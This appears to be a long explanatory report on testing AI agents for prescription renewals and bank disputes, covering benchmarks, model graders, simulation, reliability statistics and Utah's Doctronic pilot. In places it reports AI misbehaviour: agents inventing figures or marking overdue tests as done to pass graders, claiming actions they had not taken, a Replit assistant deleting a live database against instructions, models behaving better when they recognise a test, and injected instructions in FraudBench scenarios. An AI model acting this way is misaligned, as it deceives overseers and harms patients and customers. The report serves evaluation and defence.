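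The last row of the table matters most to a firm that wants to save time. Suppose it spends 2.5 hours checking each draft and 18.3 hours on each rebuild. At the rebuild rates above, GPT-5.4's drafts would take an average of about 6 hours of staff time each and Opus 4.6's about 13.5 hours, not counting repairs to the other drafts. Both figures are below 18.3 hours, but Opus 4.6's drafts would take more than twice as much staff time as GPT-5.4's, even though Opus 4.6 is faster.

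Stronger models have come out since. Epoch AI dates Claude Fable 5 to June 2026, and ARC Prize lists GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Nobody appears to have published these models' results on the tasks that Krumdick and colleagues set. The nearest substitute is Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark*, whose spreadsheets would each take an expert at least five hours. By 20 October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 76.7% on it, Opus 5.5 75.9% and GPT-6 Astra 71.7%. Opus 4.7, released in April, scored 63.7%.

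Vals AI gives no human score, so its results don't show whether agents now outperform people. But Opus gained 12 points in about five months, roughly twice the gap between GPT-5.4 and the human experts in April. If a similar gain carried over to that comparison, the newest agents would be close to the human average or above it. They still have a related weakness. When building from scratch, Fable 5.1 passed 89% of the checks on formulas but only 64% of the checks on numbers, because a correct formula gives a wrong result when one of its inputs is wrong.

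### Leaked items and saturation

A model may have been trained on a benchmark's questions and answers. An agent that would otherwise score 60% scores 68% if a fifth of the questions have leaked and it gets all of those right (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6). To prevent this, Vals AI calculates its Finance Agent scores only from 450 private questions. HealthAgentBench (Liu et al.) also guards against cheating during the test by storing the answers where the agent cannot reach them, disguising the names of patient files and switching off web search.

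Samaya's benchmark is more exposed because the company has published the requests and the marking criteria, and the agents can search the web. A future agent could find the criteria while working on a request. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the benchmark may weaken over time. Each request carries a date, and models trained on later data may answer from memory instead of doing the research the benchmark is meant to test. The researchers suggest periodically writing new criteria for later dates.

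A developer can get a similar effect without a leak by training on tasks that closely resemble the test items, as the Cura 1T developers did. Their model had to handle new patients, so it learned something general. But a buyer who compares its score with that of a model not trained this way will overestimate how much better it is at unfamiliar work.

A benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer separate good systems from better ones. This can happen quickly. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. MedAgentBench is close to saturation too, since an agent that scores 98% has failed only six of its 300 tasks. In a clinic with 200 requests a day, an agent with 98% accuracy would make four mistakes a day, while one with 99.9% accuracy would make one every five days. A benchmark with 300 tasks is too small to measure that difference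 reliably.

A benchmark can also saturate well below 100%. Vals AI has retired *CorpFin*, its test on long credit agreements, as saturated, although the best score in August 2026 was 73.2%, with the next two models within two points. The remaining 27% could be very hard questions or questions with faulty answer keys, and finding out which requires reviewing the failures.

### Unrepresentative cases and construct validity

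A benchmark's average depends on its mix of easy and hard cases. Zhang and colleagues divided their requests into three groups of nearly equal size by difficulty. Samaya's agent met 80% of the essential criteria on the easy requests, 63% on the medium ones and 37% on the hard ones, for an overall average of 60%. At a firm where 80% of requests were easy, 15% medium and 5% hard, the same agent would average 75%. A buyer who knows its own mix can recalculate the score only if the benchmark's maker publishes results by difficulty.

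Neither available benchmark matches the difficulty of the renewal agent's task. PhysicianBench consists of questions that doctors chose to refer to a specialist, so most are probably harder than a repeat prescription for lisinopril. MedAgentBench tests single steps, which are easier than a full renewal. The agent's success rate on renewals could be far from both scores, and no formula combines them into an estimate.

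Construct validity is whether a test measures the ability it is named after. Tests with similar names should produce similar scores if they measure the same ability, but in finance they often do not. Muse Spark Open, a model from Meta, ranks third on Vals AI's Finance Agent and fifty-second on its Excel Modeling Benchmark. Opus 5.5 scores 75.9% on the Excel benchmark but 30.3% on GDP.xlsx, another test of professional spreadsheet work, according to Surge AI's *DAYJOB*. Scores can also change when a test is revised. Opus 4.7 led Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* with 64.4% but scored 51.5% on the second version, which has harder questions and stricter marking. These figures are all correct, but each measures something narrower than "financial ability".

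The mismatch is worse for the dispute agent. A person who can value a buyout may not know when to press a chargeback, and neither Finance Agent nor either of the two benchmarks named FrontierFinance requires an agent to credit an account or meet a card network's deadline. Zhang and colleagues mention one benchmark aimed at operational workflows, FORCE-Bench. A bank that infers skill in handling disputes from scores on the better-known benchmarks is assuming that analytical ability generally goes with careful operations, and the scores provide no evidence for that.

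The system's name can be misleading too. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 twice, with different tools. It scored 20.7% with its built-in web search and 43.5% with six tools for financial research, so "GPT-5.5's score" means little without a description of the tools. Some of Claude Fable 5's scores partly measured another model, because testers could have the older Opus 4.8 answer requests that Fable 5 declined. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that this happened on about 8% of tasks in one index, whose makers counted Opus 4.8's answers in the published score.

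### Language models as graders

A program can check whether a prescription for 20 mg exists in the record. Research reports and letters to customers are hard for a program to judge, and experts are slow and expensive, so benchmark makers increasingly use a language model to grade such work.

Krumdick and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade spreadsheets that people had also graded. With a short general guide, its scores had a correlation of 0.20 with the human scores. With the detailed marking guide, the correlation rose to about 0.63, so its scores accounted for about 40% of the variation in the human scores. The annotators' scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the lead expert's. Even with the detailed guide, the model consistently gave the agents higher marks than people did. Sonnet 4.6 also ranked its own spreadsheets above those of Opus 4.6, and Krumdick and colleagues found enough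 bias towards its own work to leave it out of part of their analysis.

An agent can also satisfy a grader without doing the task. The invented figures made the two sides of the balance sheets match, so a grader that checked only for a match would have passed them. Similarly, the renewal agent could pass a check that no tests were outstanding by marking an overdue blood test as done.

*Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026) lists 19 weaknesses of language models as graders and proposes a remedy for each. For example, a grader may favour an answer because it comes first, is longer, or was written by a model from the grader's own family. The remedies include reversing the order of the answers, using several graders from different companies, fixing the grader's version, and comparing its marks with those of experts. The paper also recommends an expert review when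 graders disagree strongly, since averaging their marks would hide the disagreement. A survey of medical models by Ye and colleagues also recommends regular spot checks by people.

Using several graders helps less when they make the same errors. Zhang and colleagues use a majority vote of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Sonnet 4.6, which closely matched the vote of nine models in preliminary tests. This shows that the models agree, but they may all be making the same error. Vals AI uses the same three graders for Finance Agent. If they all overrate confident answers, both benchmarks will overrate the same agents, and a buyer might mistake the matching results for independent confirmation.

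Rogo, which publishes a finance benchmark of 928 questions, also reports that model rankings can change when graders mark each step of the work instead of only the final answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave confident answers without completing the process, while the smaller Gemini 3 Flash worked more methodically and did better when graders marked the steps. Much of the grading for the two invented agents doesn't need a language model, because a program can compare the dose, the amount credited or the filing date with the correct value. The maker can then reserve model graders for text such as messages to patients, and have people check a sample of those marks.

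### The case against approval on benchmark scores

Payzun and colleagues mainly argue that no bank should approve a system for live use on benchmark performance alone. They call benchmarks "sampling instruments", which can show how a model does on known kinds of task but cannot validate a particular institution's system. Their paper draws on their experience of validating such systems and contains no new measurements. They work for Prometeia, which gains if banks do more validation, because it promotes *Prometeia’s LLM/GenAI validation framework* to financial institutions and, according to *Boosting regulatory assessment with GenAI*, has built a tool that automates the validation of credit-risk models.

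A benchmark score alone does not show that a bank's AI system is ready for use. A benchmark usually tests a model or a single task, whereas a bank's system also retrieves documents, calls tools and passes cases to staff, and any of these parts can fail. A bank's products, policies and risk appetite also differ from what a public benchmark covers. Fixed questions with reference answers leave out the ambiguous requests and missing evidence that are part of daily work. When a system can act, a correct final answer may hide a wrong tool call or a skipped referral. A replacement model may also score higher but differ in when it refuses requests or how reliably it uses tools.

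Payzun and colleagues propose that a bank collect evidence on data, model design, performance, governance and IT implementation. For the dispute agent, the IT evidence would include a test of what happens when the card-network link fails on a busy day. The bank should use the evidence to decide whether to approve the system, approve it with conditions or reject it.

The first reason has good independent support, because GPT-5.5's score more than doubled with a change of tools. The second and third are mainly objections to public benchmarks, since a bank could assemble a fixed test from its own past disputes, including ambiguous ones, and run its complete agent on it. Payzun and colleagues agree that institutions need their own test sets, so their disagreement with defenders of benchmarks is narrower than their title suggests. Prometeia's commercial interest is a better reason to question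 the length of their list than to question their main claim. They do not show which of the five subjects would reveal faults that the others would not, or what a small bank could safely leave out.

Ye and colleagues value benchmarks as cheap, repeatable evidence on specific abilities, which exposes some failures early and tracks progress. At Vals AI's figure of $4.38 a question, one run of Gemini 4 Argon on the 450 private Finance Agent questions costs about $2,000. A bank can afford to repeat a test at that price whenever its supplier changes the model, but it could not repeat a year-long trial each time. According to Anthropic's marketing page *Working at the frontier*, the finance software firm Hebbia runs each new Claude model on its own set of finance tests against the model it would replace.

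Benchmarks can also rule systems out. In May 2026, a hospital considering letting GPT-5.5 handle specialist questions alone could have rejected the idea because of the 46% score, without putting patients at risk. Rejection needs less evidence than approval, because frequent failure on relevant tasks is reason enough to stop, while success on them leaves other ways of failing untested. But a low score rules out only the tested combination of model and tools. A bank that rejected GPT-5.5 for research because of the 20.7% score would have been rejecting the web search tool as much as the model. The tasks must also be no harder than the job, or a clinic might reject an agent that fails specialist cases but would renew prescriptions safely.

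### Which level of evidence a score supports

Benchmark scores are mainly evidence of analytical validity, and how strong that evidence is depends on what was tested. If a clinic runs its complete renewal agent on requests like those it receives and checks the resulting records, the score is direct evidence of how the agent handles those kinds of request. A score that a model's developer reports for other tools and tasks can help the clinic draw up a shortlist, but it is not specific evidence about the clinic's own agent.

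A benchmark offers only indirect help in assessing technical performance. It may show that a model writes malformed orders, but it does not include the clinic's own pharmacy link or the limit that should stop an opioid prescription, so engineers have to test those parts themselves.

No benchmark score supports clinical or real-world validity. Simulated patients and customers do not reproduce effects such as a patient running out of tablets because the clinic has no appointment for a blood test, or a customer giving up after a wrongful refusal. To learn about such effects, researchers have to study people who use the system or depend on it.

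## Tests of the whole agent in simulated operations

Before anyone depends on an agent, a clinic or bank can test it in a copy of its own systems. The clinic's copy would hold de-identified patient records, a pharmacy link that isn't connected to a real pharmacy, and a work queue that testers read. The test should use the same model, instructions, tools, permissions and procedures for handing cases to staff that the clinic plans to use. For an agent, this test is the equivalent of analytical validation.

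*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard format for this evidence. Hsu is a former acting head of the US regulator of national banks. In each profile, a bank would state how independently its agent works, in what setting, which actions it may take and which controls contain it. Each statement could be shown to be false. For example, the statement about permitted actions is false if the agent's login allows a forbidden action, even if the agent never attempts it. This test helps fill the gap that the three levels leave on permissions. The same product needs separate profiles for read-only access to test data and for use with live credentials. The paper is a working draft and contains no test results.

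Hospitals can draw on work by the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems, universities and software companies. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* lists dozens of measures, such as the share of tasks an agent completes without breaking a rule and the share of cases that leave a complete trace. It sets few pass marks. CHAI treats published figures as reference points and tells each organisation to set thresholds from its own baseline. CHAI's *Agentic AI — Unified T&E Framework* arranges the measures in a grid of six kinds of action and ten kinds of risk, and marks the gaps. In a version with six kinds of risk, CHAI counted 32 gaps and had no measures for how agents read health data or how they pass information to staff and other agents. Both matter for the renewal agent, which has to find a specialist's letter and refer cases to clinicians.

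In its July announcement of the framework, CHAI (2026) also cautions that many workflows don't need an agent. A conventional program that applies the renewal protocol to structured data would be much easier to test, because it does the same thing every time.

### Four kinds of evidence

The table follows a division by Payzun and colleagues, who call the four kinds black-box, grey-box, white-box and ablation evidence.

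| Evidence | What the tester examines | A fault it exposes in the renewal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final outcome | The records and messages at the end of the case | The pharmacy holds a prescription for 40 mg instead of 20 mg |
| Partial internal signals | Some of what happened on the way, such as documents opened, stated confidence or referrals | The agent never opened the specialist's letter |
| Full trace | Every step, with the values sent and the replies | The agent sent 40 mg and then replaced it with 20 mg |
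| Replay with parts swapped | The same case, run again with one part changed | The agent decides correctly when given the letter, so the fault lies in its search |

Final outcomes are the easiest to check, since a program can compare the record with the right answer. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this check misses. Seven models each handled 120 simulated customer-service cases in banking, health care and four other regulated fields. A program checked the final record, while fixed rules and a model grader checked the trace for required steps. Of the 840 runs, 69% reached the right outcome, but only 14% also followed the whole process. In banking, the figures were 94% and 6%.

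Some of the banking cases resemble the dispute agent's work. Under Regulation E, a US rule on electronic payments, a bank that requires written confirmation of a spoken complaint must tell the customer about the requirement and give the address where the confirmation should be sent. An agent could file the dispute correctly without telling the customer this, and the final record would look the same as if it had.

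The 14% reflects a strict standard, because one breach of any severity fails a run. In 71% of the runs with a right outcome and a faulty process, only the model grader flagged a breach. An expert who reviewed 120 traces agreed with 95% of the grader's fails and 70% of its passes, so most of the breaches it flagged were probably real. But the researchers had used those traces to develop the grader. Software engineers also reviewed the translation of regulations into checks, and a compliance lawyer might have defined some breaches differently.

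In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) found a similar pattern on τ-bench, a simulated customer-service desk for an airline and an online shop. Depending on the model and the setting, 27% to 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes contained a violation, such as misstating a policy or claiming an action the agent had not taken. GPT-5 was one of the three models tested and was also the grader.

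Violations differ in importance. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined traces with perfect outcome scores on a later version of τ-bench. The most common violation, with 449 instances in the traces of Claude models, was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. The instructions forbade this, but it doesn't necessarily affect the result. In 11 instances, an agent did arithmetic itself instead of using the required calculator, which could produce a wrong refund. A clinic that counts violations needs to weight them by consequence so that many formatting errors don't hide a skipped potassium check.

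Partial signals are easier to collect than full traces, but they help only if they separate good runs from bad ones. Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, had a language model rate each step of an agent's diagnoses, using hospital records for three diseases. Ratings made without clinical guidelines did not reliably distinguish right diagnoses from wrong ones. With guidelines, and with extra checks on uncertain cases, the combined score ranked a right diagnosis above a wrong one about 94% of the time. The renewal clinic's written protocol could serve as the guidelines, though renewing a prescription is a different task from making a diagnosis.

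Replaying a task helps a developer find which part of an agent needs repair. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) sets banking tasks in which the agent must find the bank's rules among about 700 internal documents. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), the best published agents completed about 25% of these tasks at the first attempt. When testers put the necessary documents in the instructions, the figure rose to about 40%. Poor search therefore explains some of the failures, but the agents still failed most tasks when they had the right documents, so a better search tool alone would not be enough.

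### Long tasks and repeated runs

If errors are independent, a renewal of ten steps, each right 99% of the time, succeeds about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). Dependence between steps can barely lower this rate, because the chance of at least one error cannot exceed the sum of the ten 1% risks, which is 10%. Dependence can also raise the rate. If all the errors fell in the same renewals, for example because the agent had opened the wrong patient's record at the start, 99% of renewals would succeed.

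A patient who renews a prescription every three months makes eight requests in two years. If each request has an independent 90% chance of success, the chance that all eight succeed is 0.9⁸ ≈ 43%. Researchers use the term pass^k for the chance that all k runs of a task succeed.

To estimate the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k runs, a tester runs the task n times and counts c successes. The standard estimator is C(c,k)/C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. It gives the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no failure. Suppose the lisinopril request succeeds in nine runs out of ten. There are 45 ways to choose eight of the ten runs, and nine of them leave out the failed run, so the estimate is 9/45, or 20%. An estimate from one task is very rough, so testers average over many. If the agent's true success rate were 90% on every task,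 the estimates would average 43%, which is the correct value. The simpler formula, (c/n)⁸, would average about 55% and overstate the agent's reliability.

These calculations assume that all tasks are equally hard, which they are not. In the retail version of τ-bench, Cao and colleagues ran each task four times. GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of single runs. If the tasks had been equally hard, it would have succeeded in all four runs on about 39% of them (0.79⁴), but it did so on 58%. It failed all four runs on 8% of tasks and had mixed results on the remaining 34%. A clinic can assign staff the tasks that the agent always fails. Tasks with mixed results are more dangerous because the agent may pass the test and later fail the same request.

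Pass@k has a similar name to pass^k but measures the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. CHAI lists it among its reliability measures for financial tasks. For an agent that succeeds half the time, pass@5 is 97% and pass^5 is 3%. Pass@k is suitable when a programmer can keep the best of five drafts, but not when a bank makes payments, because it cannot make five and keep only the correct one.

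### How many clean cases are enough

If an agent fails at a rate p and the test cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures. A clinic that runs 300 cases without a failure can therefore claim a failure rate below about 1%. To claim a rate below 1 in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 cases without a failure.

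One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the clinic would need roughly 4,700 cases with no other failures to make the same claim. The bound covers only failures that the checks can detect. If they catch half of all failures, the bound for a test with no detected failures doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

The number of cases should depend on the harm an error could cause. For the dispute agent, 300 clean cases might be enough for small credits that the bank can reverse. A claim that the agent misses fewer than one filing deadline in 10,000 needs 30,000 clean cases that each involve a deadline.

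Dependence between cases is a much bigger problem here than dependence between steps. Suppose testers produce 3,000 renewal requests from 30 templates by changing names, dates and doses. If the agent handles every request from a given template the same way, the test contains only 30 independent results, and the upper bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%. If the dependence is weaker, the effective number of cases is roughly n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of cases, m is the number per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With 100 cases per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 cases are equivalent to about 275 independent cases, and the bound is about 1.1%.

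Running 300 cases ten times each doesn't produce 3,000 independent cases. CHAI suggests reporting the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than between runs of the same task. When it is high, extra runs add little information, and the tester should write new cases. Similarly, for the dispute agent, 500 claims about one cancelled concert are closer to one case than to 500.

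Several agents can also share a fault. Hsu and colleagues note that large banks now build many agents on a shared internal platform, where a credential template that grants too much access would affect all of them. Clean tests of ten such agents are therefore weaker evidence than clean tests of ten independent agents. The draft proposes testing the platform's limits separately and withdrawing approval from every agent built on it if any of them fails.

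### Experiments with repetition, rewording and tool faults

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 general tasks that involve web research and files. It ran each task five times, with deliberate randomness in the models turned off where possible. Its consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds in four of five runs, and close to 0 if it succeeds about half the time.

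Consistency was low across all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Over about two years of model releases, overall reliability improved much less than accuracy did, although the newest models tested (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) broke fewer rules. Stronger models have come out since.

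The researchers also had a language model reword each task in five ways, adding the typing errors, abbreviations and asides found in real messages. Some models did noticeably worse on the reworded tasks, although the rewording left out nothing important. The latest models were generally somewhat better. This is a reason for the renewal clinic to test with messages like its patients' own, since an agent tested only on tidy sentences might serve confident writers better than everyone else.

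In another test, the researchers introduced faults into 20% of tool calls, such as a timeout, a server error or a refusal because of too many requests. Most models did almost as well as without faults. This is weaker evidence than it seems because, in the published procedure, the test software retries a faulty call up to three times, with chances of recovery of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only about 10% of the faults remain after three retries (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so an agent has to deal with a lasting fault in about 2% of its calls.

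A call that fails permanently in this procedure also never reaches the tool, so the experiment does not test the risk of duplicate prescriptions. To test that risk, the clinic should make the pharmacy link deliver a prescription and then lose the confirmation, and count the prescriptions the pharmacy receives.

### Unclear requests and referral to staff

A test of ambiguity needs requests that leave out information the agent needs, and rewording a clear request doesn't remove any. If a patient who takes both lisinopril and amlodipine asks for "more of my blood pressure tablets", the agent should ask which one, or whether the patient means both. A fair test pairs this request with a clear one and reports how often the agent asks when it needs to and how often it asks when it doesn't. Without the second rate, an agent could get a perfect score by questioning every patient. Payzun et al. and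 Hsu et al. both list unclear requests among the necessary tests, but neither paper has results for them.

Referrals to staff need the same treatment. CHAI separates referrals that policy requires, referrals that are appropriate because of risk or uncertainty, and rescues from tasks the agent should have managed, and it counts only rescues as failures. This prevents a developer from improving the agent's score by discouraging careful referrals, but it does not count referrals the agent should have made and did not. Suppose 50 of 1,000 simulated requests need a clinician, and the agent refers 140 requests, including 45 of those 50. The 14% referral rate does not show that the agent handled five dangerous requests alone or that it sent clinicians 95 requests unnecessarily.

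In its announcement, CHAI tells testers to look for agents that silently carry on when they should have stopped. It suggests asking clinicians how they would supervise a staff member doing the same task, then adding mistakes that a person would almost never make. For voice agents, it wants referral on clinical warning signs to be unconditional, so that nobody can weaken it to shorten calls.

An agent's own confidence is an unreliable basis for deciding which cases to refer. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task. In recent models, the ratings came closer to the actual success rate, but on the general tasks they became no better at distinguishing successes from failures, and in some of the newest models they became worse. An agent that reports 90% confidence in every case and succeeds in 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings are useless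 for choosing which cases to refer.

A correct referral can still fail if nobody picks it up. Hsu and colleagues would time how long a person takes to acknowledge the case and take proper control, and record what information reaches that person and what the agent does in the meantime. Where staff approve each action, they would insert wrong proposals to see whether reviewers notice, with the software blocking these before they take effect. If a clinician approves a planted 40 mg prescription in two seconds, the agent is in practice working without human review. This test needs the real staff with their normal workload, which is the hardest part of the configuration to simulate.

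### Permissions and hostile instructions

An instruction to the model is a much weaker limit than a block in the software. Rabanser and colleagues cite a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Testers should therefore check each permission by bypassing the model and sending forbidden requests directly to each tool with the agent's login.

Yu and colleagues tested two permission settings. In the standard setting, agents could only draft a submission, such as a dispute, and the surrounding software submitted it once the customer had confirmed the details. When they let GPT-5.4 submit cases itself, the share of runs with both a right outcome and a proper process fell from 21% to 1%. But the scoring included rules about submission, one of which forbade the agent to submit directly. Without those rules, the share was 18%, too close to 21% to show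 a difference. The restriction guaranteed that confirmation came before submission, but there is no sign that it improved anything else the agent did, such as giving the required notices.

Rabanser and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of their study. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested them in a simulated bank with 125 fictional customers, 17 tools and 698 policy documents. A language model played a dishonest caller in 107 scenarios covering ten kinds of fraud, including instructions hidden in records or messages. In some scenarios, an agent that judges each message separately will miss the danger, because a request that would be acceptable from a new caller becomes unsafe once the caller has failed a check or admitted something suspicious.

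The four agents tested handled between 49% and 65% of the scenarios safely. Their most common weaknesses included handling money mules, who move stolen money for others, and customers who lie about their own transactions. The dispute agent would deal with such customers every day. An agent also fails a scenario if it gives staff the wrong reason for a referral or leaves an important action out of the log, so the percentages don't measure the share of thefts prevented. Pai and Xian, who work at LeanMCP, call the results preliminary. They ran each scenario once, which gives each percentage a margin of error of about 9 points.

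Only nine scenarios focus on hidden instructions, so even an agent that resisted all nine could fail on up to 28% of similar attacks. A bank can learn more from such a test by running each dispute twice, with and without the hostile text in the merchant's document, and checking that the agent makes the same decision. The test also needs to include honest customers with unusual but valid claims, because an agent could resist many frauds by refusing anything out of the ordinary.

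### Why success in simulation may not transfer

In most of these experiments, a language model plays the customer. Yu and colleagues' simulated customers know the facts of their case and confirm a draft if its details match. Real customers misremember dates, approve drafts they haven't read and give up halfway. Cao and colleagues found that quirks of the simulated customer sometimes let an agent succeed by accident. The answer keys can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Agents scored clearly higher on the corrected set.

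A copy of the clinic's own systems avoids some of these problems, but it contains only the difficulties its builders thought of. Hsu and colleagues want every result to come with a list of known differences between the test and the live system, including differences in data, permissions, response times and users. They also note that a shared test environment lets banks compare agents but does not resemble any particular bank, while tests in a bank's own environment are more realistic but harder to compare.

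A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, from 2025, Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the one from a test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Both models and people spotted tests more easily in transcripts of agents at work than in transcripts of chats. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, also from 2025, Schoen and colleagues found that awareness of being tested made models less likely to break rules covertly. These results suggest that an agent can appear more obedient in a simulation than it will be in real use, although both papers used models that are now old.

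The clues can be crude. Pai and Xian had to rename accounts in their simulated bank because labels such as "acct_victim" revealed the answer. In the clinic's copy, the clues might be patients who all joined on the same day, a pharmacy that answers instantly or a record with no irrelevant letters. Testers can remove the clues they notice and run the cases again. If the agent then breaks more rules, the earlier results were too favourable. If its behaviour doesn't change, it may have ignored those clues or recognised the test from others that the testers missed.

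## Shadow running and supervised pilots on real cases

Real requests bring problems that a simulation's builders did not foresee, such as a patient's photo of the wrong bottle or a merchant's receipt in another language. A clinic or bank can expose an agent to these problems in stages, starting with cases that staff have already closed and ending with the agent acting alone on a small part of the work.

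### Five steps between simulation and full use

| Step | What goes in | Who sees the output | What testers measure | What stays invisible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past cases | Closed cases, with the records as they stood on the day | Testers | Agreement with staff's decisions or an expert's fresh judgement | The results of any choice that staff did not make |
| Shadow running, or a silent trial | Live cases as they arrive | Testers; staff work as usual | The same, plus speed, missing data and broken connections | How staff, patients and customers react; what follows from an action never taken |
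| Drafts that a person approves | Live cases | The clinician or bank employee who approves them | How often people accept, change or reject a draft | Errors the reviewer misses; how patients would fare without the corrections |
| Actions audited afterwards | Live cases | The patient or customer at once, the auditor later | Errors in audited cases, complaints, reversals | Errors outside the audit, and harm that nobody reports |
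| Limited release | Live cases from one site, drug group or size of claim | Patients or customers; staff see referrals and samples | Outcomes compared with the old process | Rare faults, and effects that appear only at full volume |

Replaying past cases takes few resources, but testers must hide everything that entered the record after the decision. If an agent handling a request from 3 March can read a potassium result from 10 March, it has information that no clinician had at the time.

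In shadow running, the agent reads live records while the software intercepts every tool call that would change something. This doesn't affect a program that only predicts a risk, but an agent often needs the result of one action to choose the next. If it asks a patient which blood-pressure tablets she means, the software holds back the message and no answer comes. If it orders a blood test, the laboratory never receives the order and no result arrives. Testers can invent the reply, but from then on they are running a simulation. A shadow run therefore tests an agent only up to the first action that needs a response.

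Staff decisions are the natural standard for judging the agent in both steps, but staff make mistakes too. If the agent and the staff differ on 60 of 1,000 renewals, a pharmacist who doesn't know who made which decision should judge all 60. The pharmacist should also judge a sample of the other 940, because the agent and the staff may both have overlooked the same specialist's letter. Shadow running might show that the dispute agent would have missed three filing deadlines in a month. But if staff paid a claim the agent would have refused, shadow running could not show whether the customer would have appealed the refusal or given up.

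Doctronic, a US company that offers an AI health assistant and video visits with doctors, has published a comparison of its system with clinicians on 500 real urgent-care telehealth encounters. The leading diagnosis matched in 81% of encounters and the treatment plan in 99.2%. Expert reviewers preferred the system's diagnosis in 36.1% of the mismatches, or roughly 34 cases. Doctronic used the study to support its application to renew prescriptions in Utah, although the study did not test renewals.

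### How Utah's pilot works

Utah announced the pilot on 6 January 2026. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes it as the first state-approved US programme in which an AI system legally takes part in prescription renewal decisions. State law normally reserves those decisions for licensed professionals, but in 2024 the legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can temporarily waive specific rules for companies testing AI.

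The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite the title, the parties signed it in October 2025. It lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. The state agrees not to enforce certain rules on unlawful professional conduct against the system's renewals, and gives similar protection to doctors named on those renewals who had no contact with the patient. Federal law still applies, injured patients can still sue, and either the office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time.

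A patient proves her identity online and photographs the label of her current medicine. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national prescription network, and refers her to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and monitoring tests. If its guidelines support a renewal, it sends the pharmacy a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to renew controlled drugs, start a new drug or change the treatment. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system, and the pharmacist or the patient can ask for a doctor.

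The Utah pilot is similar to the invented renewal agent, but the workflow in the agreement doesn't include the patient's medical record, so the system would not find a kidney specialist's letter advising against lisinopril, which is on its list of about 190 drugs. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require access to records. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state medical board, lists improved requirements for records and continuity of care among the changes to the pilot.

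The agreement widens the system's autonomy in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Two press accounts differ from the signed text. Fortune (2026) reported advance review of 250 renewals for each category of medicine, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the second phase would check only 10% of cases.

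The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often doctors agree with the system and how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy. It doesn't set a pass mark for any of them. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) states that the system must show "consistent safety" before it leaves the first phase, but gives no figure.

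### What 250 patients can establish

Under the 3/n rule, 250 patients without a dangerous error would put the error rate below about 1.2%. Another 1,000 without one would lower the bound for all 1,250 to 0.24%. The most dangerous mistake, renewing a drug that the patient should stop, can occur only when the system recommends renewal, so fewer cases test for it. If each of the first 250 patients makes one request and the system recommends renewal for 72% of them, as in the early results, there are about 180 renewals, and the bound for this mistake is 1.7%.

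The bound also applies to the average error rate across the whole list of drugs. If the 250 patients were spread evenly, there would be only one or two cases per drug. The list includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and mistakenly renewing either could cause serious bleeding. Even ten apixaban renewals without an error would be compatible with an error rate of about 26%. If the agreement had required 250 reviews per category of medicine, as Fortune reported it did, it would have provided much better evidence about the riskier categories.

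A second Utah pilot does have pass marks. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with the system on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. A system could pass the first test with four disagreements and still have a true disagreement rate of about 3.6%. It could pass the second with nine disagreements and have a true rate of about 1.6%. These marks are still much better than none, because they let the state stop a system without arguing about what counts as safe.

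### Results so far

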